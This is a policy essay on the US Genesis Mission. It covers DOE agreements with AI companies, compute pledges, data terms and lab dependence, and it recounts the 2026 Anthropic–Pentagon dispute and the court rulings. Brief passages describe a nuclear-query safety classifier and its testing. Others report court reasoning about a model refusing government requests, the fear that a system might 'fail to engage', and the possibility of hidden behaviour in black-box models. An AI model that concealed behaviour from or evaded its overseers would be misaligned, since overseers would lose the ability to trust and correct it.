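### What the 24 memorandums commit anyone to

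On 18 December 2025, the Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but not Meta. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave also signed, as did the chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Cerebras and Groq. The others range from the data-analysis company Palantir to XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs prize competitions, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). All the signatories had answered a public request for information or already had projects with the department. The department promised that any products would be "architecture-agnostic", which presumably means they will run on more than one company's hardware. That would make it easier for a laboratory to change chip suppliers, though not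 necessarily AI models.

A memorandum of understanding normally records what two parties hope to do without obliging them to do it, though a court may enforce one whose wording creates firm duties. OpenAI describes its memorandum with the department as a framework for exchanging information and coordinating work, with any specific project left to a later agreement. If that description is accurate, the memorandum does not oblige OpenAI to supply a model, or the department to buy one or hand over data.

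On the same day, OpenAI sent the White House science office detailed policy recommendations, arguing that scientists needed access to frontier models, compute and real research environments. A company discussing joint projects with the government has an obvious chance to influence the policy behind them, though officials had asked industry for ideas and could ignore what they received.

Companies and laboratories usually make real commitments through a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for a joint project. Congress created CRADAs for government-run laboratories in 1986 and extended them to contractor-run laboratories in 1989. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but may not pay the company. The company can contribute money as well. It may choose an exclusive licence, within an agreed field, to inventions that laboratory staff make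 during the project. The government can still use those inventions for its own purposes without paying. The parties can keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years.

Suppose an AI company and a laboratory discover a better battery material together. Under a typical CRADA, the company could get the sole right to sell the laboratory's invention for use in cars, while the Navy could use it in submarines free of charge. Other car makers would have to negotiate with the company. Under a memorandum alone, the company would have no such right. But the standard CRADA terms cover inventions, and were written decades before anyone could turn a laboratory's data into a commercial model. Whether the AI company could keep the test data and train on it would depend on what the two sides had negotiated.

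### The consortium and the $2.4 billion

In February 2026 the department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium as a single point of contact for partners. Its working groups work on checking models, sharing data, and setting standards for data governance and compliance, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships*. By July it included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations. Companies that want to use laboratory data therefore belong to the body that discusses standards for handling it. The department was only starting to bring in universities that July.

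The department has also brought companies in through its grants. Large teams applying to a $293 million funding round had to include a private-sector partner, and small teams were encouraged but not required to, according to Wilkinson's (2026) *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Of the 342 institutions in the winning teams, 157 were companies, 142 were universities and 16 were national laboratories. However, companies led only 19 of the 278 projects, while universities led 168 and laboratories led 87, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Many of the 157 companies probably do not make AI, since the projects cover subjects such as nuclear power and mineral extraction.

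Requiring teams to have a company as a partner can keep research close to practical problems and speed up its use. It also prevents a team with a good idea but no interested company from competing for the largest grants. The awards also benefit AI companies, because every winning team can use models and software that industry partners supply through the platform. Hundreds of research groups will build their methods around the models available there.

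The companies made their largest promise on 8 October 2026, committing $2.4 billion in AI and computing resources to the Genesis Mission. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists the 11 pledges.

| Company | Pledge ($ millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,000 | 41.7% |
| AMD | 500 | 20.8% |
| OpenAI | 200 | 8.3% |
| Anthropic | 150 | 6.3% |
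| Google | 150 | 6.3% |
| AMP | 100 | 4.2% |
| Emerald AI | 100 | 4.2% |
| Amazon Web Services | 50 | 2.1% |
| Armada | 50 | 2.1% |
| Crusoe | 50 | 2.1% |
| Micron | 50 | 2.1% |
| Total | 2,400 | 100% |

The companies promised only computing credits and tools, not cash, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. Two chip companies account for more than three-fifths of the total, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together account for about a fifth.

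The White House did not explain how the companies had valued their pledges. Suppose a cloud company gives away credits with a list price of $50 million, and running the computers costs it $20 million. The gift costs the company $20 million if the computers would otherwise have stood idle, but the full $50 million if paying customers were waiting for them. Because compute is scarce now, the cost to cloud companies may be closer to the list price, but scarcity also gives them a reason to deliver slowly. The Straits Times noted that nobody had explained how the companies would set capacity aside for scientists.

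Anthropic will spread its $150 million over three years, according to its *Partnerships*, and Amazon will do the same with its $50 million. Anthropic's $50 million a year is about an eighth of 1% of what it was spending on infrastructure and compute this autumn. The pledges are substantial for the recipients, however. If all 11 companies delivered over three years, the total would be $800 million a year, about three times what businesses spent on research at the 41 contractor-run federal research centres in fiscal 2025, although the credits are for more than 15 federal agencies and not only for laboratories.

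The government is putting in more than the companies. When the Genesis Mission expanded in July, participating agencies committed over $5 billion, and its list of challenges grew to include designing weapons components faster, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). That same month, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from consortium members, some of it direct funding. The October total may include some of those commitments, so adding the two figures could count the same support twice.

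Free credits can also be a way to win customers. Amazon will apply its credits to contracts that agencies already have, which encourages them to run more of their work on Amazon's cloud. When the credits run out, the agencies will have to pay, move the work or stop it. Anthropic made a more conventional offer in late October, a 40% discount for government customers. Both offers save public money now and make agencies more likely to still be using these suppliers when prices return to normal.

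### Terms that the public has not seen

The public announcements leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge these deals:

- the price and length of OpenAI's licence at Los Alamos, and whether the laboratories may retrain the model;
- whether OpenAI can block a use of its model or only advise on it;
- the wording of the 24 memorandums and of the agreements that followed them;
- whether companies may train commercial models on laboratory data, and what they must give in return;
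- who owns the results of experiments directed by AI;
- how the $2.4 billion will be divided among agencies and, for most of the companies, when it will arrive.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of a classified network would help foreign spies and companies do not want competitors to see their prices. But a foreign spy would learn little from the length of a licence or from a general rule on training with public data. In *Project Genesis at LLNL*, Tri-Valley CAREs, a local watchdog group and long-standing critic of Lawrence Livermore, argues for close public scrutiny of the laboratory's role because it combines classified data, experimental facilities and great computing power with weapons work. A reader can accept that argument without sharing the group's view of nuclear weapons.

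Executive Order 14363 requires the energy secretary to report each year on the scope and results of the partnerships, including any commercial use of the research. The first report was due by 24 November 2026. The reports go to the president through White House offices, and the order does not require anyone to publish them or send them to Congress.

### Testing the models for nuclear risk

The laboratories also test their suppliers' AI models for dangerous knowledge. Few others could test for nuclear weapons secrets. American law treats weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone works them out, even a private citizen or a company. An AI company therefore cannot hire ordinary experts to check whether its model reveals real secrets, because the people who could recognise a correct answer hold security clearances and may not discuss it.

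Anthropic began working with the NNSA in April 2024, and government specialists tested its Claude models in a classified setting. In August 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier, a program that reads conversations with Claude and flags those that look like attempts to build a nuclear weapon, while letting through questions about reactors or nuclear medicine. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it could share without revealing secrets, and Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations for testing. The classifier sorted about 96% of them correctly. Real conversations are more varied, so it may do worse in practice.

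Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Wired in 2025 that such tests could mislead. She argued that if a model never saw sensitive nuclear information in training, its failure to reveal secrets shows little about whether the testers' questions were thorough. She also worried about giving private companies access to such information. Her first point is a good reason to repeat the tests on each new model, since a more capable model might infer secrets it never saw in training.

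OpenAI's published work with Los Alamos has focused on biological risk. They developed tests of how much models that handle text, images and speech can help someone do practical laboratory work. These tests are a better guide to danger than written questions. OpenAI expected the work to lead to cooperation on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

Los Alamos thus examines a company whose model its own researchers use every day. An unfavourable result could embarrass a valued partner or delay a model that the laboratory's scientists want. There is no public evidence that this has softened any test, and weapons scientists have strong reasons to stop bomb designs from spreading. They also know the models well because they use them. Still, as federally funded research centres, the laboratories must avoid organisational conflicts of interest. The armed forces faced a similar problem when testing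 weapons they were eager to buy, and in 1983 Congress created a separate Pentagon office to oversee those tests and report to Congress on them. The Department of Energy could likewise separate the staff who test a company's models from those who choose and use them, and publish a summary of each result with the secrets removed.

### How Britain's agreements compare

The British government signed memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research arm, in December. Like the American ones, they promise cooperation without firm duties. OpenAI's is voluntary and leaves later purchasing decisions open. Google DeepMind agreed to give British scientists priority access to some of its scientific models and to open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026. In December 2025, it also offered all 17 US national laboratories early access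 to similar tools.

The clearest difference is that Britain published the text of its memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI, so critics could see how imprecise the terms were and argue about the wording. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and rights, called the OpenAI text hopelessly vague and warned that public data would be of great commercial value to the company.

Britain also relies on its AI Security Institute to test frontier models, rather than on weapons laboratories that use the models for their own research. The separation is incomplete because the institute belongs to the government department that signed the memorandums and wants the companies to invest in Britain.

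## Do the AI companies control the national laboratories?

On the public evidence, no AI company controls a US national laboratory. Federal officials still choose most of the research problems and pay almost all the bills. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, the NNSA halted work with the company within about a week. The companies have a stronger position on data, because the terms on which they may use unclassified laboratory data are mostly secret. The laboratories are also starting to build research systems that would be much harder than a chatbot to move to another supplier.

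### Who chooses the research problems

The Department of Energy organised the Genesis Mission around 26 challenges, which it announced in February 2026. Companies had no formal say in the list. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) explains that the order assigned the first version to the department and the final one to the White House science office.

Most of the challenges grew out of projects the laboratories already had, according to IFP, a science and technology policy think tank. For example, the challenge on cheaper nuclear energy builds on Idaho National Laboratory's digital twins, computer models that imitate a real reactor. The electricity grid challenge builds on simulations at the National Laboratory of the Rockies. The AI companies can hardly have chosen these problems, since the laboratories were working on them before the companies arrived.

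Companies also lead few of the projects, including the 12 larger ones that the department funded with another $159 million in October 2026. Universities lead seven of these and national laboratories lead four, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company developing fusion power, leads the other.

Some of the challenges suit the AI industry. One is to build better data centres faster, which would help every company that trains large models. But the administration wanted more data centres anyway, so the overlap is weak evidence that companies influenced the list.

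Scientists with free access to a language model may also drift towards questions it handles well and put off experiments that need a new instrument. IFP points out that some fields lack the data or equipment for AI to help much, and urges the department to keep funding ideas from outside the programme. An auditor could check for this drift by comparing the proposals that laboratory scientists wrote before and after they received the credits.

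### Who pays

By November 2026, companies had promised the Genesis Mission a combined $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, slightly more than the October total. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. The companies' pledges are about a third of the combined total, but they equal a much smaller fraction of the laboratories' ordinary budgets. The table spreads the pledges evenly over three years, the period that Anthropic and Amazon have set for theirs.

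| Money | $ millions a year |
|---|---|
| Three nuclear weapons laboratories, fiscal 2026 | about 11,000 |
| Department of Energy's Office of Science | about 8,000 |
| White House request for a new AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | 1,200 |
| Industry pledges, spread over three years | about 830 |
| Senate committee's proposed ceiling for Genesis work, fiscal 2027 | 468 |

The pledges come to about 4% of the first two budgets combined. This overstates the laboratories' reliance on them, since other agencies will get some of the credits. Yet the pledges are nearly twice what the Senate committee would let the department spend on the Genesis Mission. Companies could soon supply a large part of the laboratories' AI, even though they provide very little of their funding.

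Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for an AI and quantum office, which would have supported the Genesis Mission and built new AI supercomputers. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Congress had not passed a final budget by early December, so the laboratories were running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

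Nvidia, AMD and the AI companies would probably have gained from the new office, so its rejection is some evidence that they do not control the laboratories' budget. It would be stronger evidence if we knew they had lobbied hard for the office. The rejection may also make the laboratories more dependent on the companies, because a laboratory with less public money for computing has more reason to accept a company's credits. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding" and gave this as a reason partnerships matter.

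Some companies expect their gifts to pay off. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) quotes Nilanjan Sengupta of the consultancy Thoughtworks, who describes the contributions as an investment, after which "the revenue will flow". Anthropic still gets less than 1% of its annual revenue from federal contracts, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*. It therefore has little immediate need to control a laboratory, and little to fear from one that threatens to cancel its subscription.

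### Who keeps the data and the results

Members of Congress asked about data soon after the Genesis Mission began, when Gil testified to the House Science Committee. According to MeriTalk, Gil said that access to each AI model would depend on its training data. The department might share open models trained only on public scientific data, but it would not let private companies take away models that incorporated classified information. It would also use separate models for different fields, rather than one all-purpose model, to keep sensitive data from leaking between fields.

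Gil summed up the principle as "we will treat [AI models] like we treat [data]". The rule is sensible because a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. A company that received a model trained on secret measurements might in effect receive the measurements.

The harder cases involve data that is neither public nor classified, such as years of unpublished results from a materials laboratory. Gil promised that confidential data would not flow "in an uncontrolled manner to a party that should not have access". The promise does not specify which parties should have access or what they may do with the data. IFP says consortium members get access to the department's data, expertise and facilities in return for their contributions. Under a strict reading of Gil's principle, a company that trained a model on unpublished laboratory data would have to restrict the model just as it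 restricted the data. The public cannot check whether the agreements require this.

Ownership of discoveries may also vary from deal to deal. The Office of Science has made some awards through "other transactions", which are flexible agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules. They let the department move quickly and pay by milestone, but leave more of the terms on inventions to negotiation. A laboratory with few lawyers who understand AI could negotiate poor terms, and IFP recommends hiring full-time staff who know the available types of agreement.

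Public data has already helped create a valuable private technology. Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, and Google DeepMind later used it to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind has published more than 200 million predicted structures free of charge, while its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses the technology to develop drugs for profit. The original data stayed public and rivals could train on it too, but few had the computing power or staff to benefit as much as Google did. A laboratory sharing unpublished data could ask for something in return, such as free use of the resulting model by public researchers.

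### When the government ordered agencies to drop Claude

The laboratories' dealings with Anthropic are close to a natural experiment on whether they can leave a supplier. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that before Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, Claude was available at Lawrence Berkeley and throughout Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 staff. Idaho National Laboratory was trying it for coding, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The NNSA was also working with Anthropic on the classifier for nuclear weapons questions.

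On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift two limits on military use, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) told its teams to "pause work" on anything it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

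The response from the rest of the department was less clear. An NNSA spokesperson said the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The department was still giving the same answer in mid-March, when *'Nobody really knows:' Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (The Hill, 2026) reported that several agencies had received no formal instructions beyond Trump's social media post. Berkeley's 3 March notice, *Anthropic/Claude Usage Update* (Van Every, 2026), pointed staff to its latest guidance on Claude but did not itself say whether they could keep using it. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reports that compliance staff across federally funded research froze new uses of Claude, separated accounts by contract and hurried to test other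 models.

Anthropic also disappeared from the Genesis Mission's public list of partners. IBTimes UK's *US Genesis Mission Leaves Out xAI* reproduced the November 2025 list, which included Anthropic. The company was gone from the list by the middle of March, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*, and the Department of Energy still left it out in June. The timing suggests that the order was the reason, though the department never confirmed this. But a company's absence from the list doesn't necessarily mean it is out of favour. Cisco also disappeared without any such quarrel, and xAI was missing in November but signed a memorandum a month later.

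A federal court suspended Trump's order on 26 March, less than four weeks after he gave it. The GSA (2026), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then restored Anthropic's products to its catalogue and chat service. The court left agencies free to change suppliers for lawful reasons, so the laboratories did not have to take Claude back. By October relations had recovered enough for the White House to name Anthropic among the contributors to the Genesis Mission. Anthropic may have made its $150 million pledge to repair relations with the administration, to win users among scientists, or both.

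No laboratory appears to have published how the interruption affected it, and the public record does not show whether Livermore switched Claude off for all its staff. Other agencies' experiences give some idea of the range of effects.

| Agency | What it used Claude for | What happened after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding by about 100 engineers | Moved easily to OpenAI's and Google's tools |
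| State | A chatbot that could run on several models | Switched to an OpenAI model with information only up to May 2024 |
| Health and Human Services | General use, open to all staff | Thousands had a few hours to save their work, and some lost chats and code |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned | No clear replacement |
| NNSA | Nuclear-risk research and other projects | Paused the work, at a cost it has not made public |

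The Treasury and NASA entries come from FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, and the detail about the State Department's older model comes from TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’*. The account of lost work at Health and Human Services comes from an unnamed official who spoke to The Hill, and it conflicts with an internal email that had promised to preserve users' history. The official thought a gradual exit would have been merely annoying. Much of the damage therefore came from the speed of the order rather than any special difficulty in replacing Claude.

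A rough calculation suggests that a large laboratory could afford to change chatbots. If each of Livermore's 10,000 staff lost five hours to the change, at $150 an hour, the loss would be $7.5 million. If everyone lost a full 40-hour week, it would be $60 million, or about 0.5% of what Congress gave the three weapons laboratories for 2026. These hours and wages are invented, and the few teams that had built whole projects around Claude would lose more than the average. Still, the total would have to be many times larger before officials could not afford to refuse an AI company's terms.

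The episode is good evidence against control by Anthropic, since the government acted against the company's wishes and the national laboratories kept working. It is weaker evidence that the laboratories could manage without any AI companies, because rival products were ready, the interruption was short, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A laboratory would find it much harder to replace a company that left suddenly and refused to help with the move, or to cope if several companies demanded the same concession at once.

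The episode also exposed a risk that comes from the government rather than from the companies' power. A laboratory director choosing a supplier now has to consider which company the White House might turn against next. The NNSA paused its work for reasons unrelated to Claude's performance, and Anthropic told the court that government customers had only ever praised that performance.

### Systems that are harder to leave

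A laboratory would find it harder to replace its cloud provider than its chatbot. The NNSA has set up a cloud with Amazon Web Services for secret and restricted data, to connect its laboratories, factories and other sites. Restricted data is the legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons. Switching to another company could easily take years, because the NNSA would have to move that data, adapt its software and get security approval for the new system, all without interrupting work on the arsenal.

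Like cloud services, research agents may become hard to replace. Once an agent runs simulations, orders experiments and decides which results to pursue, scientists cannot swap the model inside it and assume it will behave the same way. They have to test the agent again, and in nuclear work that may require specialists with security clearances.

Such systems would give the companies leverage even if they never meant to use it. Amazon could get a better price from the NNSA at contract renewal without making a threat, because both sides would know how long it would take to move the system elsewhere. Whether this dependence could become control depends mainly on whether the government could compel Amazon to keep the system running.

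### Are AI companies just another kind of computer vendor?

People who fear that the AI companies will capture the laboratories usually point to the laboratories' dependence on private technology, the loss of their best technical staff, and the conversion of public data into private products. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 report by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, made much of the same argument about government as a whole. It argued that outsourcing deprives agencies of knowledge and talented people, and that a contractor might withhold a critical service because its leaders disagreed with government policy.

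Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, replies that the national laboratories disprove the general claim about outsourcing. They have bought supercomputers from companies such as IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise for decades, and private contractors run the laboratories themselves, yet they have kept doing science for the public. Lockwood left a national laboratory's computing centre for a job at Microsoft, and so has experience of both the laboratories and the industry, but also a professional interest in thinking well of such partnerships.

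The comparison with older vendors is a strong argument that a laboratory can buy private technology without losing control, but it fits the AI companies less well in three respects. IBM delivered a machine that the laboratory's own programmers controlled, whereas most customers use an AI model on the company's computers and under its rules. The older vendors also needed the laboratories more, because government bought many of the largest machines and could influence their design. Finally, several AI companies now plan to discover new materials themselves, which IBM did not. OpenAI's arrangement at Los Alamos, where the model's weights are stored on a government computer, is closer to the old pattern than an ordinary subscription is.

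Lockwood doubted in 2024 that a successful technology company would ever withhold a critical product over a political difference, because doing so would damage its business long after the president in question had left office. The Anthropic dispute is a partial counterexample. Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its model but was willing to keep supplying it for everything else, and the government broke off the relationship.

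The two sides agree about the staffing problem more than they admit. Lockwood expects people with AI skills to keep leaving for industry as long as government cannot match its pay, mission and culture, and complains that unstable budgets make the problem worse. Lockwood proposes that laboratories plan for constant turnover and use sabbaticals and joint appointments to attract people for a few years at a time. That would continue to bring in skills, but a scientist with a joint appointment at OpenAI should not help choose between OpenAI and Google. Neither Lockwood nor the Vanderbilt report, as Lockwood quotes it, measures how many people the laboratories have lost to AI companies, so the argument rests largely on experience and anecdote.

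The capture argument is therefore strongest as a warning about what could happen. The laboratories increasingly depend on the AI companies, and some staff do leave to work for them. But Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture also requires that policy has shifted away from the public interest, and nobody has shown that at the laboratories. If it has happened, the secret data agreements are the most likely place to find evidence of it.

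### Ways to depend less on any one company

At the House hearing, Representatives Bill Foster and April McClain Delaney urged Gil not to limit the partnerships to a select group of companies, and Gil agreed. The consortium has since grown to about 70 organisations. A larger membership alone offers little protection, because most members do not make frontier models and could not replace a member that does.

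The design of the Genesis platform probably matters more. Its gateway lets researchers choose among models without a separate purchase, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Laboratory staff built much of the platform, and users can connect their own tools to it through open protocols. The State Department's experience suggests that this kind of arrangement makes it possible to switch models, though with some difficulty. It is also the cheapest safeguard for most laboratories. They could strengthen it by occasionally running important projects on a second model, which would show how long switching would take.

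Having several suppliers would not help the laboratories resist a condition that every frontier company imposed, such as the right to keep laboratory data for training. To refuse it, researchers would need a model that no supplier could withdraw.

Open models come closest to meeting that need, because a laboratory can keep a copy and run it on its own machines. Hansen reports that in May 2026 the AI company Reflection AI announced a memorandum with the department to provide an open-source AI platform for all 17 national laboratories. Neither side answered Hansen's questions, and the memorandum is a plan that does not yet give the laboratories an alternative. Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, which would matter little for sorting old measurements but could matter a great deal for designing experiments at the limit of what AI can do.

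The laboratories can also build models themselves. IFP thinks many of the 26 challenges will need specialized models, since a general language model cannot meet them alone. It sees good reasons for laboratories to build these models when they have unusual knowledge, will publish the result openly, or will train their scientists through the work, but it advises them to be selective because industry already leads in much of AI for science.

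The laboratories have far too little money to build a general frontier model. The full $467.8 million in the Senate draft would have covered little more than four days of Anthropic's spending on infrastructure and compute this autumn. A model of how plutonium ages or how a reactor behaves is a more realistic goal, because it can be far smaller and the laboratories have data for it that no company can legally buy.

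The Vanderbilt report proposed that government go further by owning and operating cloud infrastructure, data and model development, and by regulating private AI companies somewhat like public utilities. It argued that a public alternative would restrain private prices, give agencies enough expertise to judge what they were buying, and keep national security from depending on the wishes of powerful individuals. The Biden administration's more modest plan for the Energy Department, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology, never got beyond the planning stage.

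Lockwood's main objection is that government could not hire the people it would need. Given what AI companies pay, Lockwood calls absurd the hope, expressed in the report, of finding more affordable staff who care about the mission. Utility-style rules might also push AI development abroad, since a data centre, unlike a water company, need not be near its customers. Lockwood adds that private industry already relies heavily on open-source software that government can use and help improve.

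These objections are persuasive against publicly duplicating the whole AI industry, but much less so against building a small public capacity. The laboratories already operate some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and they could keep enough specialists to run an open model, test private ones and maintain a basic service if a supplier left. Even if this capacity did not match the best commercial systems, it would let officials refuse a company's demand without stopping the work, which is what they need to avoid being controlled.

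Full public ownership would also move power to whoever runs the government. The 2026 order reached the laboratories within days even though Anthropic owned the technology and could go to court. If the Department of Energy had owned the technology, a president could have withdrawn it from scientists or changed its rules, and no company could have sued.

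## Does the US government control the AI companies instead?

The US government has a great deal of power over AI companies but does not control them, if control means that they cannot in practice refuse its demands. Federal officials can shut a company out of contracts, restrict its exports, demand its documents and perhaps compel it to work for them. In 2026 they did or threatened all of these. The speed with which Trump's order reached the laboratories also supports the view that the government controls the companies, which is the reverse of the critics' claim. Yet Anthropic refused the Pentagon's main demand, kept refusing after the government punished it, and then held the largest share offering in history.

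### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic had been a trusted supplier to the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it reached an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for defence customers were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the undisputed facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

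In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Chief executive Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The first reason is a supplier's warning about its product, but the second is a political judgement because it implies that a legal use can still be unacceptable.

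Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Amodei by email for three months. Michael later said that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. That arrangement could leave a commander waiting for a company's permission during an operation.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to either designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused, although the first would treat Claude as a danger to national security and the second would treat it as essential.

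The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other orders. Hegseth threatened to use it to get Claude without the two limits. The limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, so an order overriding the contract might have been enough for many purposes. But if Claude had learned in training to decline a task, Anthropic's researchers would have had to retrain it. A government would find it hard to make unwilling researchers do that well.

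Hegseth never invoked the act, so the courts did not have to decide whether it extends this far. It would be easier to use against a supplier that threatened to abandon a system the government depended on, such as the NNSA's cloud, because ordering a company to keep delivering what it already sells is much closer to the law's ordinary purpose.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic.

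Hegseth's addition was the most dangerous part for Anthropic. The company could do without its federal contracts, but not without its main computing suppliers, Amazon and Google, which are also military contractors. If they had followed Hegseth's post literally, Anthropic could hardly have kept Claude running. Anthropic told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. One outside brief called the measures "attempted corporate murder". Judge Rita Lin wrote in her March decision, posted as *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, that they might not be murder but would cripple the company.

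OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo leaked to The Information, Amodei told his employees that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly the limits it had punished Anthropic for requesting. But much depends on the wording, because a ban covering only surveillance that was already illegal would have given the Pentagon everything it wanted from Anthropic.

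The government also kept negotiating with Anthropic and using its models after calling the company a danger. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites CNBC reporting that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war. By April the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly deploying Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding security flaws in software.

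### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin suspended Trump's order, the contractor boycott and one of the designations on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they gave more weight to the problem of courts managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026) reports that the Pentagon reviewed its designation in June and upheld it.

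The final rulings also went in opposite directions, partly because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Lin applied a law that covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and on 27 August she ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition. The D.C. Circuit applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September, two of three judges upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, so training Claude to decline certain tasks counted as manipulation, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

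The courts also disagreed about the danger. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trains each model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also cited government requests that Claude had refused. One came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage", MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

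That fear is reasonable for any AI model, including OpenAI's and Google's, because nobody can yet inspect one thoroughly enough to rule out hidden behaviour. The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The appeals court thought Anthropic differed in its willingness to enforce its limits, while Lin thought the difference was its public criticism of the Pentagon.

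Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing protected speech. She relied on a Pentagon memorandum in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Both motives could have been at work, but Lin's account explains the boycott better, because a buyer that only wanted different terms would not have needed to forbid its contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business.

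Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. She did not believe Congress had intended this. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise says the ruling could turn a law aimed at hostile suppliers into one that officials can use against domestic companies.

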